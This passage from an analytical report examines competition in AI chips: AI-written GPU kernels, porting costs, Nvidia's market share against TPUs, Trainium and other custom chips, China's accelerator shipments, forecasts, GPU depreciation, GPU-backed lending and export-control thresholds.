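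A faster kernel may also barely speed up the whole model. If a kernel takes 5% of the running time, doubling its speed makes the model only 2.6% faster. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) therefore takes its tasks from records of real services and weights each kernel by the time it takes there. *KForge* (2026) generates kernels for four kinds of accelerator and tests them inside complete models. In one AMD result cited by Shan and colleagues, rewriting a single kernel made a whole model about 22% faster on the MI355X, while attempts to speed up the experts' matrix multiplications stalled at a speedup of about 1.1 times.

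Tests on chips other than GPUs are newer. *JAXBench* (2026) has 50 tasks for Google's TPU v6e and compares AI-written kernels with hand-tuned ones. An earlier benchmark used a much older TPU, with matrices too small to fill the chip's grid of multipliers. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tests the same 110 operations on six hardware platforms, all in Triton, so that results can be compared across chips.

Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that Mythos Preview got prompt processing for one of Anthropic's models working on AMD's chip in about three days and wrote almost all the kernels. Anthropic says such work had taken up to 12 months. Tom Brown, the company's head of computing, told an AMD conference that one engineer had connected Claude to a rack of MI355X GPUs, asked it to get the machine running and left for the weekend. Fierce Network's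 *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* quotes him as saying that performance kept "going up and up and up".

This does not contradict *KernelBench-Verified*, which measures AI-written kernels against a compiler that already works well. On a chip with missing or slow kernels, a system can be very useful without matching such a compiler, and the one at Anthropic also had days of feedback from real hardware. But the three days covered only prompt processing (prefill), not decode, where small delays between kernels and between chips matter more.

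### Who gains from cheaper porting

Shan and colleagues once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia in AI, mainly because of AMD's software. By July 2026 they gave it a great chance, if it could solve its problems with manufacturing racks and supplying its own programmers with GPUs. They changed their view partly because, with AI agents, their team of two and a half engineers could get new models working within days of release and fix faults in the public software, which they say would have been impossible three to six months earlier. They also think AMD benefits from publishing the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels, because agents can read and change it.

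Nvidia's programmers can use the same agents. When the Chinese model MiniMax-M3 came out in June 2026, AMD took the lead in SemiAnalysis's benchmark within days, but Nvidia soon caught up. Nvidia also has far more hardware for testing, which matters because every agent needs GPUs to test its code and one engineer may run dozens of agents. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD's programmers have less than a tenth of the stable GPU capacity that Nvidia's have, even after a planned addition of 8,000 GPUs.

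Nvidia's lead in training examples is probably less secure. Ouyang and colleagues note that CUDA made up only about 0.07% of a large public collection of code used to train AI models, and other kernel languages have had fewer users. But a chip maker can produce more examples by having AI systems write kernels and keeping those that pass its tests. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) is a collection of AMD kernels for training models, and its developers used it to train a small model with eight billion weights. *KernelBenchX* notes that public code for any platform seldom records how fast it runs, so models learn what a good kernel looks like better than what makes it fast.

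Nvidia's remaining software advantage lies increasingly in running one model across many GPUs. According to Shan and colleagues, public software for CUDA has been able to run prefill and decode separately while also spreading a model's experts over many GPUs since early 2024. The first public version for AMD arrived in January 2026, and in July the combination did not yet work on the MI455X. Testing this combination requires whole racks rather than single chips, which makes AMD's shortage of hardware more serious.

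For the largest buyers, porting costs little compared with what they spend on computing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's computing bill at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. If porting its models to a new chip took 40 engineers a year, at $500,000 each, it would cost $20 million. A chip that cut the annual computing bill by just over 0.1% would cover that, even if new models and new chips meant repeating the work every year. Since a few companies like this run most of the world's AI computing, CUDA protects Nvidia less than it would if the same demand came from thousands of small customers.

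A company that spends $10 million a year on GPUs would need almost seven years to recover $20 million from a 30% saving, so it would have to rely on the chip makers' software. Amazon's TorchNeuron makes moving easier by running PyTorch programs on Trainium. However, Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA's Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) warns that customers still have to replace their own CUDA kernels and that the test version has compatibility gaps.

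## What buyers have actually done

Porting software is a small part of the cost of changing chips for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing, so if such companies preferred another kind of chip to the GPU, their orders should shift within a few years. Most of the largest buyers now order several kinds of chip, and Nvidia supplies only about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But Nvidia's sales are still roughly doubling every year, and nearly all of the companies that order rival chips still buy GPUs.

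### What the market shares count

Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* adds up the computing capacity of AI chips sold since the start of 2022. By this measure, Nvidia's share fell from 100% in early 2022 to 65% at the end of 2025, when Google had 18%. The 100% is partly an artefact of the data, which include no TPUs before late 2022, although Google had been using them since 2015.

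Capacity here is measured in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic rate as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. The choice of unit makes a large difference. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia and Google in the third quarter of 2024.

| Measure | Nvidia | Google | Google's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.07 million | 0.56 million | 34% |
| H100-equivalents | 832,000 | 183,000 | 18% |
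| Amount paid | $23.1 billion | $2.1 billion | 8% |

Most of Google's chips that quarter were TPU v5es, which cost about $2,700 each and had a fifth of an H100's peak rate. Google also avoided Nvidia's margin on them, so any share measured in dollars understates the TPU's importance. Some analysts give Nvidia a much larger share than Epoch AI does. *Nvidia Fiscal Q2* (Kindig, 2026) cites roughly 90% of the accelerator market for the Hopper and Blackwell generations.

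H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure because they ignore memory. Epoch AI considers them most accurate for training. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its peak arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so shares of inference work could differ considerably from shares of H100-equivalents.

The counts are also uncertain. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about which TPUs Google had bought, which raised its estimate of TPU capacity by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%. Two months later, it cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. The Nvidia estimates are more certain because Nvidia reports its revenue. Even so, Epoch AI estimated 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, when Nvidia said it had shipped three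 million.

Nvidia's share also differs from the GPU's share. A customer who moves from Nvidia to AMD reduces Nvidia's share but still buys GPUs. Adding a Groq rack from Nvidia reduces the GPU's share without reducing Nvidia's, because Groq's chips are not GPUs.

### Falling share and rising sales

NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. That is seven times its data-centre revenue for the whole fiscal year that ended in January 2023.

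Share and sales can move in opposite directions because the market is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose that all the chips in use at the end of 2025 add up to 100 units, 65 of them Nvidia's, and that Nvidia wins only half of what buyers add in 2026:

| | End of 2025 | Added in 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 100 | 230 | 330 |
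| Nvidia's chips | 65 | 115 | 180 |
| Nvidia's share | 65% | 50% | 55% |

In this example, Nvidia's installed capacity nearly triples while its share falls by ten points. Cumulative share also changes slowly. Nvidia's share of new orders could fall to 50% in a single year, but its share of total installed capacity would take several years to fall that far.

New sales seem to be moving towards TPUs. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which makes most TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 2 million H100s. Nvidia's shipments for the same period can be estimated only roughly. Park (2026), in *NVIDIA's $96B Quarter Proves the Compute Landlord Thesis Is No Longer Speculative*, puts its data-centre revenue at $89 billion in the quarter to July. If four-fifths of that paid for chips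 rather than networking, at about $43,000 for a chip with 2.5 times an H100's peak rate, Nvidia shipped about 4 million H100-equivalents. The October quarter's revenue would give 5 million. TPUs would then make up around 30% of the two companies' new capacity, compared with 22% of their combined total at the end of 2025.

The revenue gap remains wide. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom sold $16.7 billion of AI chips in its quarter to early August, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Custom accelerators for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta made up 73% of that, according to TIKR, or about $12 billion.

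Nvidia's accounts contain a hint that some buyers are substituting other chips for GPUs. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits the $107.6 billion into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from everyone else. Sales to everyone else rose 195%, which implies that sales to the largest cloud companies, the buyers most likely to have their own chips, rose only about 71%. But the largest cloud companies also rent GPUs from smaller ones, so some of their demand may be counted in sales to everyone else.

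There is less sign that Nvidia is losing the inference market, where the calculations suggest GPUs are weakest. In June, Chen (2026) reported that Nvidia's dominance was extending from training into inference (*Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*).

### Google and its TPU customers

Google is the clearest case of a large buyer that has mostly stopped depending on GPUs. An article on longform.social, based on Epoch AI's data, puts Google's computing capacity at about five million H100-equivalents, of which TPUs supply about four million. That total was more than any other company owned at the end of 2025. Google still buys Nvidia's newest systems, partly because its cloud customers want to rent them.

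For years, other companies could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's data centres, but Google now sells them too. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told investors in September 2026 that its TPU business was twice the size of the nearest cloud competitor's. The competitor is presumably Amazon. GO Markets puts Amazon's chip business at more than $20 billion a year, but that includes Graviton CPUs and the Nitro chips that manage its servers, so it doesn't show how much Amazon's Trainium AI chips bring in.

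In October, Oracle announced that it would rent out Google's TPU 8t and 8i from 2027, which makes it the first large rival cloud company to do so. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, connects this with Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, which describes very large commitments to TPUs:

- $161.2 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom
- $114.5 billion with Google Cloud, for TPUs and other services in unstated proportions
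- a possible further $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing from 2028 to 2031

By Parekh's count, these total roughly $400 billion, about half of Anthropic's computing commitments. Only the leases, about a fifth of the commitments, are both firm and certain to be for TPUs. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* puts Anthropic's demand at five gigawatts of chips in the next year and another ten the year after.

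Anthropic also trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, which makes it the best example of a leading AI company that doesn't build mainly on GPUs. According to press reports, it is working on its own chip too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and OpenAI about 1.7 million. Both rent nearly all of their hardware, so ownership figures don't directly show which chips they choose. A cloud company may own a chip that it bought only because an AI company had agreed to rent it.

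### OpenAI and Cerebras

OpenAI has spread its orders even more widely, though it started with Nvidia GPUs. Besides Jalapeño, the chip it developed with Broadcom, it uses or has ordered chips from AMD, Amazon and Cerebras. In October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs. At the time, OpenAI was advertising for an engineer to lead the tuning of its models for TPUs, in both training and inference.

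Most of these purchases are still to come. Futurum Group reports that Broadcom expects OpenAI to take more than five gigawatts of custom chips in its 2028 fiscal year. Parekh recounts that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put OpenAI's commitment to Nvidia servers at about $600 billion through the end of 2030. At least for now, OpenAI seems to be using other chips alongside its GPUs rather than replacing them.

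OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras is smaller but more informative about architecture. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Cerebras would supply 750 megawatts of computing for inference. Press reports valued the deal at more than $10 billion, and even a few times that sum would be small compared with $600 billion. OpenAI wanted the wafer-sized chips for fast answers, the job they do best, as the benchmarks would lead one to expect.

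The deal also reduced Cerebras's dependence on a single customer. When Cerebras first filed to go public, in 2024, the Emirati company G42 had provided 87% of its revenue for the first half of that year. Cerebras withdrew the filing in 2025 and went public in May 2026. The offering raised money for its next chip on a scale that Graphcore, for example, could not match. But it is evidence of what investors expect, and little evidence of how many customers want the chips.

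### Nvidia and Groq

Nvidia was the most important buyer of Groq's design. On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia, and CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion. Investors had valued the whole company at $6.9 billion three months earlier. The licence was non-exclusive, and Groq kept its name and cloud service. But its founder, Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, went to Nvidia, as did many of its engineers.

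The $20 billion price was large for a company of Groq's size, but Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in that much in about two and a half weeks. Within a year Nvidia was selling Groq 3 LPX racks. Those sales count towards Nvidia's revenue, so an analyst who watches only Nvidia's market share could miss a shift away from GPUs.

The deal shows how an incumbent with far more money than its challengers can absorb them. A start-up with a better design for one job has to find customers, software engineers and factory capacity. Nvidia already has all three, so the design may be worth more to Nvidia than to anyone else, including the start-up's own investors. Nvidia can't do the same with Google and Amazon, which are too large to buy and have no reason to license their chips to it.

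### China as a natural experiment

Governments have reduced the supply of GPUs in China for reasons that have little to do with how good the chips are. This resembles an experiment in which buyers suddenly have to manage with fewer.

The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) relays the split: 1.016 million were not GPUs and 991,000 were, the first time that GPUs had been in the minority. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) lists the suppliers:

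| Supplier | Share of chips shipped |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

Tom's Hardware reported an earlier count in which Nvidia's share was just under 60%. Compared with the first half of 2025, Nvidia's shipments fell 44%, from about 1.21 million chips to 678,000. Over the same period, shipments of non-GPU accelerators rose by about 450,000, somewhat less than Nvidia's drop of 530,000.

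By a rough calculation from these numbers, Nvidia's lost supply accounts for at least half of the fall in its share from just under 60% to 34%, and perhaps nearly all of it. If Nvidia had shipped as many chips as in 2025 and every other company's sales had been unchanged, its share would have been about 48%. With more Nvidia chips available, Chinese suppliers would probably have sold fewer, which would have raised Nvidia's share further.

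Government policy has affected both the supply of Nvidia chips to China and the demand for them. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) cites Washington's limits on powerful chips, Beijing's promotion of local ones and the approval Chinese companies need to import Nvidia chips. In December 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a full-strength chip from the generation before Blackwell. According to Tom's Hardware, months passed before Chinese companies could order it, and then only for certain institutions and uses. Beijing's import restrictions suggest that Chinese buyers would not otherwise choose Huawei's chips over Nvidia's.

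Chip counts also don't account for differences in performance. Until April 2025, Nvidia's main product in China was the H20, which Epoch AI rates at 0.15 H100-equivalents. It rates Huawei's Ascend 910B at about 0.35 and the 910C at 0.77. Huawei's chips therefore had more arithmetic throughput than the H20, the weakened GPU that Nvidia could legally sell, though the H20 had enough memory bandwidth to do well in decode. An H200 has nearly seven times the H20's peak rate. If 95,000 of the 678,000 chips Nvidia sold in 2026 were H200s and the rest were H20s, it would have sold as much peak computing power as a year earlier, when nearly all its chips were presumably H20s. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from a Chinese news site, notes that IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34%.

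The experiment shows that buyers can run a great deal of AI on other chips when they have to, despite CUDA. It is much weaker evidence of what they would choose freely. Where they still have some choice, the hardest work seems to stay on GPUs. Levi Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Nvidia kept its lead in training the most advanced models. Orders for Ascend chips would be a real test of technical merit only if both governments lifted their restrictions. Nvidia doesn't expect that soon, and its forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no revenue from AI chips in China.

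### Why buyers choose something else

Outside China, companies have four main reasons to buy something other than an Nvidia GPU. The rival chip may have a better architecture for the job, it may be cheaper because the buyer avoids Nvidia's profit margin, GPUs may be hard to get, or the buyer may want a second supplier to bargain with. Only the first means that the GPU is not the best design for the job. Each reason should lead to somewhat different behaviour.

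| Motive | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better architecture | Buyers use the chip for the jobs it suits, even at a GPU's price | Orders stop when Nvidia cuts its prices |
| Lower margin | The rival's advantage is much smaller at production cost than at selling price | Buyers who pay a full markup still prefer the rival |
| Scarce supply | Buyers take every kind of chip and return to GPUs when they can get more | Orders continue when GPUs are plentiful |
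| Bargaining power | Buyers test the rival, get better terms from Nvidia and order little | Buyers move large, lasting workloads to the rival |

Nvidia's purchase of Groq's technology is probably the best evidence that buyers choose other chips for their architecture. Nvidia doesn't pay its own margin on GPUs or need a rival chip to negotiate a lower price, so it must have expected Groq's design to do something its GPUs could not do as well. It may also have wanted to keep Groq away from a competitor. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could also have played a part, since Groq's chips don't need it.

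The earlier price comparison pointed to Nvidia's margin as the reason TPUs cost less, but a fairer comparison also removes Broadcom's margin. Per H100-equivalent, Google paid about $4,600 for the TPU v6e, less than a third of the roughly $15,000 that buyers pay for a B200. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom keeps 50% to 65% of the TPU's price as gross margin, which puts the TPU's production cost at $1,600 to $2,300 per H100-equivalent. The B200's production cost is about $2,800 on the same basis, only 1.2 to 1.7 times as much, and that includes far more memory. Most of the price gap therefore disappears at production cost. Outside customers pay Google's markup as well as Broadcom's, so Anthropic presumably saves less than Google does, though it has still committed to TPUs on an enormous scale.

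Scarcity is harder to rule out. A commentator quoted on longform.social said that a supplier that is "essentially the only game in town" can influence price, terms and availability. Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, so it seems to expect parts to stay scarce. But a TPU also needs HBM and space in TSMC's factories, and chips may not be the tightest constraint. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Hock Tan of Broadcom told analysts his company could ship "significantly more" chips but worried about whether customers could install them in time. A customer who lacks buildings and power gains nothing from a second source of chips unless those chips do more work per watt. Tan sells the chips, so he has reason to describe demand as limited only by construction.

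OpenAI's dealings with Google in 2025 look most like bargaining. According to Parekh, OpenAI began renting TPUs, a new deal with Nvidia followed, and OpenAI said it had no current plans to use TPUs. The purchase it was planning in October 2026 looks more serious, since a company that only wanted leverage would have little reason to hire someone to tune its frontier models for TPUs. Large buyers have the size to bargain. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

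Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the latest quarter, slightly higher than a year earlier. It should have fallen if buyers had bargained prices down. The company forecasts 71% to 72% for the next quarter, but higher memory prices could explain that just as well as discounts. Nvidia may be making concessions through financing instead. It has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, and in August it agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for a data centre in Ohio that will use only its chips. This kind of support makes GPUs cheaper for OpenAI without lowering their list price or Nvidia's reported margin, so buyers may have placed some GPU orders more because of the financing than because of the chip.

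Better evidence of why customers buy TPUs would come from contracts that state the price per chip, and from records of which jobs a company runs on which hardware when it has spare GPUs and TPUs. Without those, the best time to watch buyers will be when GPUs are next plentiful. Customers who bought TPUs because of a shortage would then return to Nvidia, and a deep price cut would win back many who had left because of Nvidia's profit margin. Customers who kept ordering TPUs when GPUs were both plentiful and much cheaper would probably be doing so because TPUs suited their work better.

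## Forecasts, and what investors and regulators stake on them

Lenders have already financed GPUs whose revenue must repay the loans over several years, and the United States limits chip exports with a formula based on arithmetic speed. Both are relying on a guess about which chips will do AI's work. Analysts have predicted since at least 2018 that custom chips would soon take over much of that work.

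### How earlier forecasts turned out

John Hennessy and David Patterson, two pioneers of processor design, predicted in a 2018 lecture that the next decade would bring "a Cambrian explosion of novel computer architectures". Peake considers this prediction fulfilled, with dozens of architectures in serious development, but he lists only four kinds in real deployment: GPUs, grid-based chips such as the TPU and Trainium, Cerebras's wafers and Groq's chips. The GPU's lead doesn't contradict the prediction, which was about the variety of designs, not their market shares.

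Thompson and Spanuth expected demanding applications to move to specialised chips, while everything else stayed on CPUs that hardly improved. The first prediction has largely come true, although most AI work moved to one widely sold kind of chip rather than to many narrow ones. TechInsights' *Narrative* puts GPUs at 66% of the $136.3 billion market for data-centre processors in 2024, CPUs at 17% and ASICs at 15%. The second prediction looks doubtful, because CPU sales may grow enough to fund substantial improvements. The CPUs' 17% comes to about $23 billion, and *AMD苏姿丰：预计到2030年AI加速器市场将达到1.4万亿美元*, from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects data-centre CPU sales of $220 billion in 2030. AMD sells CPUs and so has an interest in a high forecast, but even half that amount would pay for a great deal of development.

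Forecasts with dates are easier to check. In *Artificial-intelligence hardware* (2018), Batra, Jacobson and colleagues at the consulting firm McKinsey expected ASICs to take about half of data-centre training from GPUs by 2025. For inference, they expected CPUs to have 50% of the market and ASICs 40%, leaving at most 10% for GPUs. Tractica's *Deep Learning Chipset Shipments to Increase to 2.9 Billion Units Annually* (2019) predicted that ASICs would bring in more revenue than any other type of deep-learning chip by 2025. According to TechInsights, data-centre GPU sales were still more than four times ASIC sales in 2024. Even measured by computing capacity, Nvidia alone had 65% of the total at the end of 2025.

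Batra and colleagues noted that Google's TPU could store a whole model on the chip and that Graphcore was adding far more on-chip memory than a GPU had. Language models later became too large for the memory of either chip. Batra and colleagues were right that GPUs would probably become more customised for deep learning, which helps explain why the even split did not happen.

Deloitte's *Hitting the accelerator* predicted that FPGAs and ASICs would make up more than 25% of data-centre machine-learning chips by the end of 2018. This prediction is hard to check because Google did not publish how many TPUs it had. If Deloitte was right, little changed over the next five years, since Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024) put custom ASICs at 30% of accelerators in 2023.

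Forecasters made a bigger mistake in underestimating the size of the market. Tractica expected sales of all deep-learning chips, including small ones in consumer devices, to reach $72.6 billion in 2025. The research firm Omdia later expected $207 billion that year from data centres alone, although it had previously forecast only $151 billion for 2029, according to Lightwave's *AI data center chip to grow to $151B market in 2029*. Gartner (2024) forecast in August that data-centre GPU revenue would pass $51 billion in 2028, but by TechInsights' figures it was already about $90 billion in 2024. Sales of custom chips did grow, but so much new demand went to GPUs that this had little effect on Nvidia.

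### What forecasters expect now

In most current forecasts, custom chips outnumber GPUs by 2028. In the table below, JPMorgan's figures come from 钛媒体's *摩根大通：2027年定制AI芯片出货量占比或超越GPU*, Omdia's from 第一财经's *Omdia：预计2028年AI ASIC出货量将超过GPU* (2026), Counterpoint's from Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* and Futurum's from Techstrong.it. Su's figures come from 金融界's *AMD预计2030年AI加速器市场规模达1.4万亿美元，发布多款数据中心新品，披露AI合作进展* (2026), and those of Akarca, who founded the software company Callosum, come from EconoTimes' *Nvidia faces smaller AI chip share as alternatives grow, Akarca says* (2026).

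| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | May 2024 | Custom chips make up over 50% of accelerators by 2028 | Sells market research |
| Su, AMD | July 2026 | Accelerator sales reach $1.4 trillion in 2030, with GPUs still dominant | Sells GPUs |
| Omdia | August 2026 | 10.5 million custom chips and 10.1 million GPUs ship in 2028 | Sells market research |
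| JPMorgan | October 2026 | Custom chips go from 32% of units in 2025 to 56% in 2027 | Serves investors in chip companies |
| Akarca, Callosum | November 2026 | Nvidia's share shrinks, with no date or amount | Sells software for mixing chips |
| Counterpoint | Not given | Over 15 million custom chips ship in 2028, more than GPUs | Sells market research |
| Futurum | Not given | GPU sales reach $385 billion in 2029 and grow faster than sales of custom chips | Sells market research |

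The forecasts that custom chips will overtake GPUs all count the number of chips. JPMorgan expects companies to receive about 14.8 million custom chips and 11.6 million GPUs in 2027. If the average custom chip did half as much arithmetic as the average GPU, custom chips would provide only 39% of the new capacity. GPUs lead by more in revenue. *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU* (李, 2026) reports that JPMorgan values the custom-chip market at $60–70 billion for 2026, less than Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter. Omdia expects GPUs to bring in more revenue than custom chips until 2032, because each GPU costs so much more.

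JPMorgan's crossover also depends heavily on Google, whose TPUs make up 9.5 million, or about two-thirds, of the custom chips the bank expects in 2027. Omdia forecasts almost 30% fewer custom chips for 2028 than JPMorgan does for 2027. An error of one or two years in the crossover date would not be unusual. TechInsights had expected ASIC shipments to catch up with GPU shipments by 2026, but JPMorgan now estimates the ASIC share for that year at 41%.

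None of these forecasters predicts that GPU revenue will fall. Futurum's research director says that growth in custom chips (also called XPUs) "does not imply that XPUs will replace GPUs". JPMorgan similarly describes cloud companies as tuning chips for particular jobs and reducing their dependence on GPU supplies, which would divide the work between custom chips and GPUs.

### Why a better chip does not switch off an old one

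Existing GPUs would still have value even if buyers stopped ordering new ones. An owner can't recover the purchase price by switching a GPU off, so it makes sense to keep running it as long as its output sells for more than the operating cost.

Suppose a Blackwell GPU costs $35,000, the middle of the price range given earlier, and lasts six years. That is $5,833 a year. Nvidia's eight-GPU Blackwell server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or about 1.8 per GPU. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the average US industrial price in 2024, a year's electricity costs about $1,253. A rival chip with a slightly lower total cost per token would win the next order. But to make the owner switch the GPU off, it would have to push the price of tokens below the cost of the GPU's electricity, so its own total cost per token would have to be lower by a factor of

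$$\frac{5{,}833 + 1{,}253}{1{,}253} \approx 5.7$$

The factor depends on the assumptions. It is about nine for a $40,000 GPU that lasts five years and draws 1.4 kilowatts. In the first example, it falls to 3.3 if cooling, repairs and staff double the running cost.

Rents are far above this floor. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 an hour for October 2026 and a median advertised price of $3.53. An H100 and its share of the server draw up to 1.3 kilowatts, which costs about 10 cents an hour. The transaction price could fall by 96% and still cover the electricity.

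The calculation changes when a site has run out of power or space, because each old GPU then takes up capacity that a newer chip could use. At $2.74 an hour, a fully rented H100 earns about $18,800 a year per kilowatt. Blackwell GPUs using the same power would cost about $3,300 a year per kilowatt to buy. Replacing the H100s would therefore pay if the new chips earned 17% more per kilowatt, or 35% more if servers and networking doubled the price.

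In practice, operators seldom do this. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that companies rarely dismantle or move a rack once they have installed it. New GPUs are also scarce, and customers hold contracts for the old ones. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* even gives power constraints and old infrastructure as reasons old GPUs stay profitable. For example, an air-cooled hall may not be able to take a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs, even if the rack would earn much more.

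### How long GPUs last in the accounts

Companies depreciate a GPU by spreading its cost over its expected life, which most large cloud companies set at five or six years. A $35,000 GPU costs $5,833 a year over six years but $11,667 over three, so the assumed life makes a large difference to profits. The investor Michael Burry claimed in November 2025 that the cloud companies' assumptions would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

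Two blog posts, *Depreciation* (2025) and *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026), compare AI chips with Bitcoin-mining machines. Miners spread the cost of a machine over five years, although its economic life was about 16 months. But AI has no equivalent of Bitcoin's difficulty rule, so old GPUs would lose income that quickly only if the supply of tokens grew much faster than demand.

Physical wear doesn't seem to be what limits how long GPUs stay in service. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google's cloud service retired its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. At one American supercomputing centre, technicians replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year, though these rates are based on only six replaced cards. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% comes from Meta's count of interrupted training jobs, and a restart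 fixes most GPU memory errors.

Older GPUs have also kept earning money. According to Tom's Hardware, CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, has a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. It also re-rented a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price. CoreWeave chooses which contracts to talk about, but wider price data show a similar pattern. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* reports that one-year H100 rents had risen 40% from their low in October 2025, even though Blackwell chips were producing up to 30 times as many tokens per second as H100-generation chips had a year earlier.

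Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* offers one explanation. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a small mixture-of-experts model, an A100 at full use produced a million output tokens for $0.12 in rent, compared with $0.27 for an H100 and $0.15 for a B200. The A100 is slower but cheap enough to rent that it can still compete on work that isn't urgent. The measurements came from different software setups, so the ranking is uncertain. Ornn also estimates that a five-year A100 rental costs 80% as much per hour as a one-month rental, compared with 60% for the H100 and 54% for the B200. These figures are analysts' estimates, not sellers' offers. Ornn has an interest in the subject because it is developing financial products that protect owners against falls in GPU values, as a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* explains.

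All this evidence comes from a period of shortage. Hourly H100 rents had earlier fallen 60% to 70% from their 2024 peak, according to Barkr, which tracks prices of used GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that by early 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Rents recovered even as the chip got older, so they depend more on supply and demand than on age, and they could fall again if supply caught up.

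Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* cites an estimate that AI computing brought in $25 billion outside China in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $21 billion of depreciation. That leaves $4 billion for electricity, staff and interest. If GPUs lasted half as long as companies assume in their accounts, depreciation would be about $42 billion and the industry would be making a large loss.

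### Loans that GPUs have to repay

The Blackwell GPU in the example has to earn about 81 cents an hour to cover its purchase price and electricity, but only 14 cents to be worth running. At 50 cents, its owner would keep it running but lose money and perhaps default on a loan. A rival chip could therefore ruin companies that borrowed to buy GPUs even if all the GPUs stayed in use, because whoever bought them cheaply from the lender would keep running them.

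CoreWeave's lenders agreed to six-year depreciation with no resale value at the end, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies also forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. They therefore have to repay the loans from rent, and when the first contract ends, the customer will not pay more than it would cost to produce the same computing itself. Microsoft, which designs its own AI chips, provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Cheaper custom chips would help such a customer negotiate better terms, even if it never moved its work to them. CoreWeave depended less on any one customer in the first half of 2026, when the largest provided 40% of its revenue.

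A lender is safest if the first contract repays the whole loan. If repayment depends on a second contract, the lender is betting on what GPU hours will be worth years from now, when several forecasters expect custom chips to outnumber GPUs in new shipments.

### How export rules measure a chip

US export controls on chips are based mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Under the rule of October 2023, exporters need a licence to send China a chip that scores 4,800 or more. A Rubin GPU scores at least 140,000. Lower limits apply to chips with high performance per square millimetre. For a chip like Nvidia's H20 the limit was 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368.

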